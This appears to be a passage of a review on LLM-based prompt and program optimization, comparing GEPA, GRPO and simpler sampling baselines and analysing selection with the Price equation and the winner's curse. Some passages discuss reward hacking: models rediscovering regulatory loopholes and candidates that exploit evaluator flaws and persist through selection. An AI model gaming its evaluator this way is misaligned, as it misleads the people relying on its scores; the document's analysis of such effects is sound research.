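| Benchmark | Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | Find the documents needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Use an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
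| IFBench | Follow precise constraints on the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve mixed maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

According to the paper's summary, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The percentages are percentage points. The largest lead, 19 points, was on HotpotQA, but the 35-fold reduction was on IFBench, where GEPA reached its final prompt after 678 rollouts and led by less than 3 points. A whole GEPA search used 3,936 rollouts on average, about a sixth of GRPO's budget. On AIME, GRPO won by 6 points.

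GRPO was also a fairly weak baseline here. It gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. In the main experiments it trained only a small set of added weights, although training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap between the two methods. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The comparison is good evidence that prompt search gains more than GRPO from a few thousand rollouts, but it doesn't show which method would do better with many more.

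GEPA beat MIPROv2 by an average of 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini. The lead of "over 10%" in the paper's summary holds only for some of the benchmarks. Prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2.

### What written feedback adds

A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information about a run that may be thousands of words long. If the system gets a question about an archipelago wrong, a score of zero does not show whether the search, the summary or the final answer was at fault. GRPO can locate the fault only by comparing many runs. The transcript often shows the mistake directly, and the evaluator can add detail. For HotpotQA, the evaluator lists the relevant documents that the system has not yet found. For IFBench, it lists the constraints that the answer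 broke, and for code it can include the compiler's error message. A proposer with substantial prior knowledge of search queries may need only one such record to write a general rule.

GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidates on the validation set, and it doesn't give the proposer those transcripts. It reached its best prompts after 79 to 737 training rollouts, and on one benchmark it matched GRPO's best validation score after six.

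But GRPO never received the lists of missing documents. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that a richer critique may improve a search whether the method changes prompts or weights, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to changing prompts. Another experiment by Agrawal and colleagues partly separates the factors. They gave nearly the same feedback and the same budget to TextGrad and Trace, two other optimizers that revise text in response to written comments. With GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad averaged 59.1 and Trace 56.3, compared with 65.2 for GEPA. Feedback alone therefore does not explain GEPA's results, and its way of choosing parents probably accounts for some of the difference.

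TextGrad's comments are called "textual gradients", by analogy with the gradients used to train neural networks. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this analogy in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They found that such methods often improve prompts, but that the analogy does not accurately explain how the methods behave.

Evolutionary search without such comments can do worse than reinforcement learning. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a model searched for profitable strategies under 32 real regulations, restored to their form before known loopholes were closed. With the same number of rollouts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes and EvoPrompt rediscovered 53%.

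### Replications and failures

GEPA's gains have held up in some later tests and disappeared in others. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) reran GEPA on the same six benchmarks. It raised the average by 10.9 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and by 11.4 with Qwen3 8B, close to the 12.2 and 9.6 in the original paper. With Merge, Qwen3 8B again fell below its starting score on IFBench. These were single runs, and the set-up clearly matters. Before any optimization, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3% on AIME 2025 in Chen's test and 27.3% in the original, a larger difference than any optimizer's gain on this benchmark.

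Chen focused mainly on a much simpler method. It shows a model a few random examples of the task, asks for a prompt, scores that prompt and keeps the best one so far. The model sees no transcripts and never edits an earlier prompt. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this method had the same average score as GEPA, 61.1%, and used fewer than half as many rollouts. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and almost 5 points higher on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method scored higher on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench.

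In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on two newer models that reason at length before answering. On 250 competition maths problems, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%, beating a hand-written prompt in both cases. Some of DeepSeek's gain came from how it presented its answers. The evolved prompt told it to output only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had narrowly failed to match the answer key now matched it.

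On HotpotQA, GEPA did not measurably improve either model. With Qwen, it returned the one-line starting prompt unchanged. This version of the benchmark supplies the documents, so there were no search queries to improve, and both models already scored above 81%. The handwritten prompt slightly lowered both models' scores.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a general account of such differences in *p1*. Suppose a search tries N prompts on one question, M times each, and prompt n has a true chance p_n of producing a right answer. The expected variance of the measured scores has two parts:

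```
luck:             (N-1)/N² × sum of p_n(1 - p_n)/M
real differences: 1/N × sum of (p_n - average p)²
```

If two prompts have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and each is tried once, luck contributes 0.1225 to the expected variance in their scores, 49 times the 0.0025 contributed by the real difference between them. With 100 tries each, luck contributes about half as much as the real difference. A search can make progress only where the real difference is large enough to detect despite luck.

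Gao and colleagues used a small Qwen model to measure how much of the variation in accuracy came from the prompt and how much from luck. On IFBench the choice of prompt made a large difference, and GEPA raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.1%. On AIME most of the variation came from luck, and GEPA left accuracy at about 47%. Using more questions did not necessarily help, because different prompts worked better on different maths problems and the differences cancelled out. The researchers' method selects the few questions on which prompts differ most, then uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts. With just two AIME questions from 2024, it reached 54.0% on the 2025 problems. Giving GEPA the same two questions as its training or validation set did not improve its results.

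The kind of edit may also matter. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared optimized prompts from several systems. Edits that made a prompt more complex tended to be associated with worse results in maths and multi-step questions, while instructions to work step by step were associated with better results in logic. The study was observational, so the edits did not necessarily cause the differences.

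### Overfitting to a few dozen tasks

Good test tasks are scarce, and each extra one adds to the compute needed to score every candidate. Agrawal and colleagues had 45 validation problems for AIME, so a single answer was worth 2.2 points. When a search compares many prompts on so few problems, the winner's score is likely to be partly luck. In Chen's experiments, the simple method chose a prompt that scored 80% on 15 AIME problems and 48% on the held-out test. On IFBench the score fell from 97% to 52%, though that test also contains kinds of constraint that the training tasks lack.

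A longer search can make this worse. When Chen tripled the budget on LiveBench-Math, validation scores went up and held-out scores went down. The choice of tasks in the set also matters. A prompt chosen on the first 15 AIME problems in the file scored 46% on the test, and one chosen on a random 15 scored 55%.

Written feedback creates a second way to overfit, because the proposer can copy details of the training tasks into the prompt. GEPA's standing instructions to the proposer are to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and include it, which encourages such copying. One AIME prompt that Gao and colleagues examined contains a passage about line segments of length one between the x-axis and the y-axis, which would help with very few other problems. On PUPA, Chen found that GEPA's prompt of about 6,000 characters, full of special cases, scored 90.1%,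 while a much shorter prompt built around a general rule for removing private details scored 94.1%.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested how a tuned agent handles new tasks. They used GEPA to tune an agent on difficult computer tasks, and its success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that included new tasks, the tuned agent solved 54.5% and the original 56.8%. The percentages fit a set of 22 tasks with two attempts at each, so the difference would be one attempt out of 44. The contents of the prompt are better evidence of overfitting than the scores, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks. The researchers work for a company with a competing optimizer.

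GEPA has some protection against overfitting because its proposer reads only training tasks, and GEPA chooses the final prompt using validation tasks. A lesson that helps with just one training problem should not improve the validation score. Agrawal and colleagues found that scores dropped less from validation to test for their evolved instructions than for prompts built from worked examples.

Memorizing is harmless when only the evaluator's tasks matter, as in AlphaEvolve's search for a single construction. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA this way to write code for an AMD chip, with the same tasks for training and validation. Average use of the chip's vector-processing capacity rose from 4% to 31%. When other tasks matter too, a memorized detail is a fault, and the loop can keep it just as it can keep an exploit.

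### Successors

Several newer systems change one part of GEPA's loop. Yuan and Qian's *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) presents Forge, which uses each failure to write new training tasks as well as a new prompt, so the search does not keep returning to the same few examples. Its prompts scored an average of 16.5 points higher than the starting prompts across eight benchmarks. GEPA+, a variant in *ROMA* (2026), scored 32.3% on AIME 2025 with 150 task evaluations, while GEPA scored 30.0% with 560.

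Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, replace the fixed loop with an agent that decides which tasks to run, when to validate a prompt and when to return to an earlier one. The validation tool shows the agent only the overall accuracy, so it cannot copy details from the validation tasks. At the end, the agent reviews the whole history and picks or writes a final prompt. It does not have to choose the one with the highest score. With the same number of calls to the model under test, it beat GEPA on four benchmarks, by between 1 and 2 points on three of them and by 11 points on a set of computer tasks.

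Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) train the proposer instead. In *RLPE*, a model with 9 billion parameters reads ten transcripts and writes a prompt, and its reward is the prompt's accuracy on those ten tasks. After 12,800 attempts on each benchmark, it wrote better prompts than GEPA on two of the three benchmarks, even though GEPA used a much larger model as its proposer. On the third, GEPA led 50.8% to 46.6%. The reward is a single number, as in GRPO, but the model learns from it how to use written feedback.

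## What planning contributes and what selection contributes

Mutations in biological evolution arise without regard to whether they will be useful, but a language model trained on a great deal of code may choose edits to a program because they are likely to help. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how much such foresight changes a process of trial and selection. They focused on human thought, but much of their work also applies to a search loop. An equation from population genetics shows how the effects of editing and selection add up.

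### Blind variation

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that every real gain in knowledge comes from a process he called blind variation and selective retention. His last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), reprints the core of the argument. The process needs a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to preserve and copy the selected ones. In an evolutionary search, the proposer supplies the variation, the evaluator and the loop select among the variants, and the archive preserves the selected ones.

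Campbell used "blind" to describe a variation that goes beyond what its author could foresee, which need not be random. Trying an idea that a scientist already knows will work adds no knowledge. When the scientist doesn't know, the ideas that succeed were as blind at the outset as the ones that fail, and only testing can tell them apart.

Campbell argued that people don't try things indiscriminately because shortcuts such as eyesight and reasoning hold knowledge from earlier rounds of blind variation and selection. In his account, each shortcut also contains some trial and error of its own, which takes the place of bumping into things or dying. A language model fits this description fairly well, because its weights store patterns from human-written text, much of which records what people tried and what worked.

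Critics objected that human guesses, unlike mutations, are guided. Stein and Lipton, in *Where Guesses Come From*, accept that rules of thumb guide much of people's guessing, but argue that the rules themselves arose by blind variation and selection. But if any amount of foresight can count as the stored result of earlier selection, it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict the theory. Simonton (2022), the theory's most active defender among psychologists, admits in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that it can look like a tautology, though he thinks it makes testable predictions.

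Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree. He describes an idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much its creator knew about that usefulness beforehand. He then defines:

```
sightedness = p × u × v
creativity  = (1 - p) × u × (1 - v)
```

An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 gets 0.25 on both measures, so it is partly guided and partly blind. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA fit together, he knew that one of four combinations had to be right, so v was about 0.25 for each.

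A lucky guess and an expert's well-founded choice can have the same p and the same u, and differ only in v. The selection loop treats the two alike because its evaluator measures only u. Simonton warns that a lucky guess may later prove to be a fluke that works only under unreliable circumstances.

Gabora (2013) objects to a different part of the theory, arguing that each sketch Picasso drew for *Guernica* changed the criteria by which he judged the next, so the sketches were never a single generation from which he could select. The objection hardly applies to FunSearch, where the same code scores every candidate in the same way. It applies more to AlphaEvolve's search mode, where each program starts from the best construction found so far, so a program that would have scored well early in the run may achieve nothing later.

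### Trying things out in the head

An animal that can learn only by acting may not survive its first mistakes. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) sorts creatures by how they deal with this problem. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection tests the whole organism. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat those that bring a reward. Popperian creatures try actions out in their heads and discard the bad ones, which "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase Dennett takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have designed, especially words.

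Planning sets Popperian creatures apart. Dennett concludes that the feedback for an imagined trial must come from an "inner environment" in the head that usually favours the actions the real world would reward. This inner environment must hold a lot of accurate information about the world, though it need not be a miniature copy of it. An imagined trial cannot reveal a danger that this information leaves out.

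In a search loop, the evaluator tests the proposer's ideas in place of the real world. In the packing example, putting each item in the roomiest box looked sensible until the evaluator counted 120 boxes. But the evaluator only models the task people care about, so a proposer can forecast a score correctly and still be wrong about how useful the program will be. Google's data-centre rule, for example, had to succeed first in a simulator and then in actual data centres.

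Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, adds that language lets people record their mistakes and study them at leisure, much as high-speed photography lets them study events too fast to follow. Without a record, it may be impossible to work out which step caused a failure, a problem AI researchers call credit assignment. GEPA's transcripts provide such a record for a frozen model, which cannot otherwise remember its last failure.

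### Selection and control

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any option and get a score for it, and only its final choice needs to be good. A controller gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows one path, and each turn affects which turns it can make next. *Control vs Selection* contrasts the missile with finding the same target using a device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back.

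FunSearch is a selection process in this sense, because a bad packing rule wastes only the computing time needed to run it. The proposer inside the loop is closer to a controller, because every evaluation takes time that the search can't recover, so the choice of the next candidate matters. Demski points out that any efficient search contains some control of this kind, and that powerful controllers often contain a search. A chess program can't take back a move in a real game, but it picks the move by examining many possible continuations. Its search can be only as good as its model of the game. Demski compares this relation to the one between a map and the territory.

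The balance between planning and selection depends on how much compute each evaluation takes. If evaluation took no compute, a system could check every option and take the best. A system that can't evaluate anything has to submit one untested option, perhaps guided by information about the scoring, such as its source code. Predicting which options will score well is more useful when each trial takes more compute. AlphaEvolve's trials can take far more compute than FunSearch's, which may be one reason why stronger models helped AlphaEvolve but not FunSearch.

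Demski doesn't think the distinction between selection and control is precise, and says he is "still somewhat confused" about it. Planning also doesn't match control exactly, because a model that imagines five edits and submits the best one is doing a small selection within its internal representation of the problem.

### What a planned edit can do

Suppose a program needs five corrections, and a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of making any one of them. A search that needs all five in the same edit will take ten billion attempts on average. If the score goes up with each correction, the search can make them one at a time, in no more than about 500 attempts on average. But many evaluators give no credit until the whole program runs. A proposer that understands the program can still make all five changes together, as the model did with five bugs in the experiment by Lehman and colleagues.

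Background knowledge also reduces the number of attempts needed. When AlphaEvolve replaced the training method Adam with AdamW, it changed a single line to use a method that people had already invented and tested. Georgiev and colleagues describe such edits as "intelligent, syntactically-aware modifications" and say they draw on the parent programs and the user's advice.

A proposer can also predict how the evaluator will respond to its ideas and drop the poor ones before submitting them. Suppose one possible edit in 100 is an improvement, and the proposer keeps 80% of the good edits and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, it submits 8 good edits and 99 bad ones, so the evaluator runs about 13 candidates for each improvement instead of 100. The proposer also drops two good edits, and nobody will find out because the evaluator never runs them. These are likely to be edits that contradict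 the model's assumptions about the problem.

*Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell on an early example of this trade-off. The Logic Theorist, a program by Herbert Simon and his colleagues, looked for proofs in logic. It kept steps that made a formula more similar to the one it was trying to prove. Campbell called this rule a partial truth. It made the search much shorter, but it ruled out proofs that begin by moving away from the goal. He argued that the program still had to generate alternatives blindly in the space that remained.

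A language model's knowledge similarly narrows its proposals. The model can't propose ideas it is unable to conceive, and it may reject a good idea because it predicts the result wrongly. It may also be able to write an unusual program but almost never do so, because most code in its training data looks different. More rounds of selection alone don't remove these limits, since the evaluator can reward only what the model submits.

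Planning also usually covers just one edit. Dennett quotes the computer scientist John Holland on "stage-setting" moves, which bring little immediate benefit but make a later advantage possible. For example, reorganizing a program's data might allow a later change to split the work among several processors. If the reorganization alone makes the program slower, its score falls and the loop may discard it. Even if the program survives, the next call to the model may include the code without the plan behind it. Archives such as MAP-Elites preserve some low-scoring programs, but they choose them for being different, not for any planned use. An agent that can make both changes before submitting a candidate avoids the problem for two-step plans.

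### What selection can do without understanding

Selection can build something that no single plan contained. The computer scientist David Silver, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, describes the training of Google DeepMind's Go programs as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner patterns that human players had refined over centuries. It later dropped some of them for previously unknown patterns, which professional players now study. Planning contributed to this result, because the program looked ahead during its games, but no one planned the sequence of discoveries.

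*The trial-and-error method* argues that the success of evolutionary theory proves blind variation to be sufficient for selection to work, but not necessary. Any kind of trial will do, as long as something removes the bad results and keeps the good ones. A search can therefore benefit from an edit even when the model's reason for making it was wrong. FunSearch's second packing rule may be an example, since its code did not show why it worked.

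Selection may also preserve a behaviour that works only because two things usually occur together. Dennett recounts that the researcher Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, which plastered the loudspeakers with mud. In a river, that sound usually means a dam is leaking, so a beaver that covers the source of the sound will repair its dam. The behaviour could therefore evolve without the beaver understanding leaks, which became apparent only when an experimenter played the sound without a leak.

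A selection loop has the same limitation, because it acts on the score without a record of what caused it. Campbell made a similar point about beliefs, observing that the cycle of variation, selection and reproduction described his relatives' Appalachian churches as well as it did science. The survival of a belief is therefore evidence of its truth only if truth had a large part in selecting it. Campbell called the several factors that act together in selection "co-selectors". Hydrodynamics, hunting habits and the bodies inherited from their ancestors all help to explain why killer whales and sharks have similar shapes. A program in an archive likewise reflects the task, the evaluator's quirks, the code it started from and the tendencies of the model that wrote it.

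### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published a way to separate selection from the changes that occur between parent and offspring. For a search, it reads:

```
change in mean score = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄
```

Here z is a candidate's score, w is the number of offspring it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the mean of w over all candidates. Δz is the average score of a candidate's offspring minus the candidate's own score. E is the mean over all candidates in the parent generation. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the mean of w·z minus the product of the means of w and z. It is positive when candidates with higher scores tend to leave more offspring.

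*The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* uses an equivalent form for changes in gene frequency. The first term gives the effect of selection. In a search, the second term, which biologists call transmission bias, gives the average effect of the edits.

Suppose an archive holds four candidates with scores of 10, 12, 14 and 20. The loop gives the top two candidates two offspring each and then replaces the whole generation:

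| Candidate | Score z | Offspring w | w·z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Mean | 14 | 1 | 17 |

The covariance is 17 − (1 × 14) = 3, and w̄ is 1, so selection adds 3 points. If the offspring were exact copies of their parents, the new mean would be 17. If the proposer's edits instead added 1 point on average, the second term would be 1, the total change would be 4, and the new mean would be 18. Candidates A and B have no offspring, so Δz is undefined for them, but they contribute nothing to the second term because their w is zero.

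Now suppose the edits are random and lower scores by 3 points on average. The second term is −3, which cancels the gain from selection and leaves the mean at 14. In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank (2011) uses the ratio of these two effects to connect a range of problems in biology. Inherited information lasts only where selection outweighs the decay from imperfect copying.

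A search can progress through its best candidates even when the mean score does not improve. Suppose that the four random edits change the scores by −4, −5, +2 and −5. C's offspring score 10 and 9, and D's offspring score 22 and 15. Their mean is 14, so the generation as a whole has made no progress, but a loop that keeps its best candidates can continue from the one that scores 22. Edits that usually do harm are therefore tolerable if they occasionally help and the evaluator takes little compute to run. This is why FunSearch could use about a million samples from a weak model.

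The equation also holds whatever the causes are, so it doesn't show what would have happened without selection. Suppose a proposer ignores the parents in its prompt and always writes the same program, which scores 18. With the four candidates above, the equation still assigns 3 points to selection and 1 to the edits, even though the new programs would have scored 18 if the loop had picked parents at random. To separate this case from real accumulation, researchers have to run the model without the loop and compare the results.

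### Merit and error

A measured score can differ from a candidate's true value for the task. Let m be the candidate's true merit and e the evaluator's error, so that z = m + e. The selection term then splits into two:

```
Cov(w, z)/w̄ = Cov(w, m)/w̄ + Cov(w, e)/w̄
```

Suppose the evaluator scores three of the four candidates correctly and gives D 8 points too many:

| Candidate | Score z | Merit m | Error e | Offspring w |
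|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean before selection | 14 | 12 | 2 | |
| Mean of selected parents | 17 | 13 | 4 | |

Selection raises the mean score by 3, of which 1 point is merit and 2 points are error. C has the most merit, but D has the highest score in the archive. If D instead had a merit of 2 and an error of 18, the mean score would still rise by 3, but the mean merit would fall by 1.5.

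If D's extra points came from luck, an unedited copy would score about 12 when the evaluator ran it again. If D instead exploits a flaw in the evaluator, the copy will score 20 every time, so repeating the test won't reveal the flaw. Edited descendants can also inherit the exploit.

An edit can raise the score by increasing merit, error or both. A proposer that can forecast scores is therefore more likely to make good edits, but it can also be more likely to produce exploits.

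If the error is independent of merit and both follow a bell curve, the share of the selection gain that is real equals the variance of merit divided by the total variance of the scores. When merit and error have equal variance, half the gain is real. The share can be much smaller for prompts. Suppose two prompts have true success rates of 50% and 60%, and a search tries each on one problem and keeps the winner, breaking ties with a coin toss. The winner's expected score on that trial is 80%, while the average for the two prompts is 55%. But the search picks the better prompt only 55% of the time, so the winner's expected true success rate is 55.5%. Only half a percentage point of the apparent 25-point gain is real.

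### The best of a thousand

This effect grows with the number of candidates. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the item's value the most, which economists call the winner's curse. A search can suffer from it even when no candidate exploits anything. Suppose that 1,000 candidates are equally good, and that the evaluator adds independent, normally distributed noise to each score. The top score will be about 3.2 standard deviations of noise above that candidate's true value:

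| Number of equally good candidates | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If 1,000 prompts each have a 50% chance of solving any problem, the best of them would score nearly 80% on a test of 30 problems and about 59% on a test of 300. A larger test shrinks this excess over 50% by reducing noise, while a longer search slowly increases it.

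Demski compares the simplest kind of selection, a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, to selection bias in statistics. One case of that bias is the winner's curse, in which the top candidate's score tends to overstate its quality. The filter still finds something useful if the candidates differ in quality, because part of the winner's lead then reflects merit. The overstatement is smaller when the candidates come from one lineage, since close relatives tend to succeed and fail on the same problems.

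Some searches avoid the curse. If a program produces a cap set of 512 lists and the evaluator checks every possible line, the size is exact, and trying another million programs would not make it less reliable. The curse applies when a fixed set of test cases stands in for a wider range of problems, because the winning program may happen to do better on those cases than on the rest.

### What selection leaves unchanged in a frozen model

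A language model's weights determine how likely it is to write each possible candidate in response to a given prompt. If the model is frozen, the search loop can change the prompt but not those probabilities. The examples that selection puts in the prompt can still change the proposals a great deal. A model might almost never produce a certain trick on its own but readily copy it from a parent program, so one rare success can make the trick common in later rounds. Because the model itself hasn't changed, a new search that starts with an empty archive will begin with the same low chance of producing the trick.

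If the model is retrained, whether on accepted edits, as in the walking-robot experiment, or through reinforcement learning, it retains some of what selection favoured and can carry that into other tasks. AlphaGo Zero's discoveries were stored in its weights, while FunSearch's were stored in its archive. If the model is frozen, a person who finds an exploit can delete it, along with its descendants and any notes about it. Given the original prompt, the model is then exactly as likely to propose the exploit as it was before the search.

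## Experiments on how much the loop adds to the model

The most direct way to measure what the loop adds is to switch it off and keep everything else the same, which is called an ablation. Novikov and colleagues ran five ablations of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, two tasks from their white paper. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

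| Version | What changes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always edits the starting program | Both |
| No context | The prompt leaves out background on the problem | Both |
| Small model only | One small model replaces the mix of models | Matrix multiplication |
| No evolved instructions | The model no longer writes part of its own prompt | Matrix multiplication |
| No full-file evolution | Only one function of the program can change | Matrix multiplication |

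The AlphaEvolve team ran each version three times with different random seeds, and every version did worse than the full system. Without evolution, the model still makes many edits and the evaluator still picks the best one, but no edit can build on another. The lower scores are therefore good evidence that building on earlier edits helped on these two tasks. The size of the benefit is harder to judge because the white paper gives the results only as curves of a combined score. AlphaEvolve had also set records on both tasks.

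None of these versions replaces the language model with random edits, but FunSearch's developers tried that in the search for large admissible sets. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, gives the figures, some of which he got from the developers by email. The starting program scored 1,161 points below the optimum. FunSearch's best run narrowed the gap to 468 points after 840 calls to the model and to 75 points after about 89,000, and closed it after 1.7 million. With hand-written mutations instead of the model, the same loop needed more than a million variants to get within 800 points of the optimum.

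The model thus got further in 840 attempts than the hand-written mutations did in a million. But the last 75 points took another 1.6 million calls, so the model's knowledge of code saved the most time early in the search.

### Larger models and better prompts

FunSearch did not benefit from larger models. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that their results were "not too sensitive" to the choice of model, as long as it had trained on enough code. Davis suggests this is because FunSearch's prompt never mentions cap sets or the program that will use the priority function, so a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use that ability.

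AlphaEvolve's prompts describe the problem, and stronger models help it. The ablations fit Davis's explanation, but they remove the background and the stronger model separately, so they don't test whether a strong model needs the background to be useful.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model on an autocorrelation problem, where the task is to find a non-negative function whose convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak for a given total area. They ran 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but was about 15 times cheaper per input token and 30 times cheaper per output token. If its calls were about as long as the expensive model's, it cost roughly a tenth as much overall. The cheap model tended to need relatively more calls on harder problems, and on Nikodym sets extra calls did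 not make up for its being weaker.

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for dense networks in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. They began each search with cheaper models and brought in Claude Opus 4.6 after 100 iterations. They observed that the cheaper models could design a basic program, but that the last improvements needed the stronger model. This was not a controlled test, because the stronger model always started from a better program than the cheaper ones did.

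The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. In the Nikodym experiment, a hint that a better bound was possible was enough to improve AlphaEvolve's sets. The problem and the evaluator did not change, so the system could already write the better programs but did not do so without the hint. The number in the hint may also have helped the model reproduce a construction from its training data. Only two experiments were compared, so some of the improvement could also be due to chance.

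More detailed hints also worked. When the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper with a complicated Nikodym construction, it reproduced the construction in a few hundred iterations and slightly improved on it for small primes. On the autocorrelation problem, after they told it about a known way to choose the direction of each adjustment, it developed search methods that lowered the best known bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032.

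### Independent sampling against evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. In *independent sampling*, the model writes many programs from the same prompt, and the researchers keep the best. In *sequential sampling*, the model writes a first batch of 20 programs. The prompt for each program in later batches includes three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors. After ten batches, the method starts again from scratch.

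Sequential sampling has no archive and does not favour high-scoring programs as parents. It still allows some selection, because the prompt includes the score of each earlier program and the model can choose which one to build on.

The first test covered nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve itself was not available to the researchers, so they used ShinkaEvolve, one of the open systems, and gave each method $20 per problem. Four of the problems show the range of outcomes:

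| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible (Heilbronn problem) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
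| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The researchers also estimated how often each method would match or beat ShinkaEvolve if they repeated the experiment. Their estimates averaged 41% for independent sampling and 73% for sequential sampling.

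Gideoni and colleagues credit most of the mathematical results to the people who set up the problems. One example is the uncertainty inequality, which limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, using earlier mathematicians' formula with a few adjustable numbers. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the formula to make it more numerically stable and allow more terms. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

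Independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best circle packing once the prompt included a function that computes the largest radii for a given set of centres. But ShinkaEvolve did worse when it started from a better program. It found the best packing in all three runs that started from a crude program, but in only one of the three that started from a better one, which arranged the circles in rings.

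The second test was to design *agent scaffolds*, programs that make several calls to a model and combine the answers. The researchers compared the evolved scaffolds with majority voting, which asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The questions came from the AIME mathematics competition, with the 2024 problems used for the search and the 2025 problems as a held-out test. After the search, the researchers ran every scaffold ten more times on each set. These are the accuracies in per cent:

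| Scaffold | 2024, first score | 2024, ten new runs | 2025, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 5 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 25.0 |
| Majority vote of 10 | 32.2 | 37.0 | 28.7 |
| ADAS (an evolutionary system) | 26.7 | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 34.4 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Independent sampling | 35.6 | 26.7 | 24.7 |

The scaffold from independent sampling scored 9 points lower when it was rerun on the same 2024 questions. Only luck had changed, so the drop is an example of the winner's curse. The majority votes had not been selected for their scores, and their scores did not fall. When the researchers tested promising scaffolds on more runs before choosing, independent sampling found one that scored 29.0% on the 2025 problems, about the same as a majority vote of 10.

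In the third test, each method had 24 hours to build a model for each of ten past machine learning contests. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such contests, on six of the ten, and independent sampling did so on three. Programs for these contests almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers let both sampling methods fix errors in their programs.

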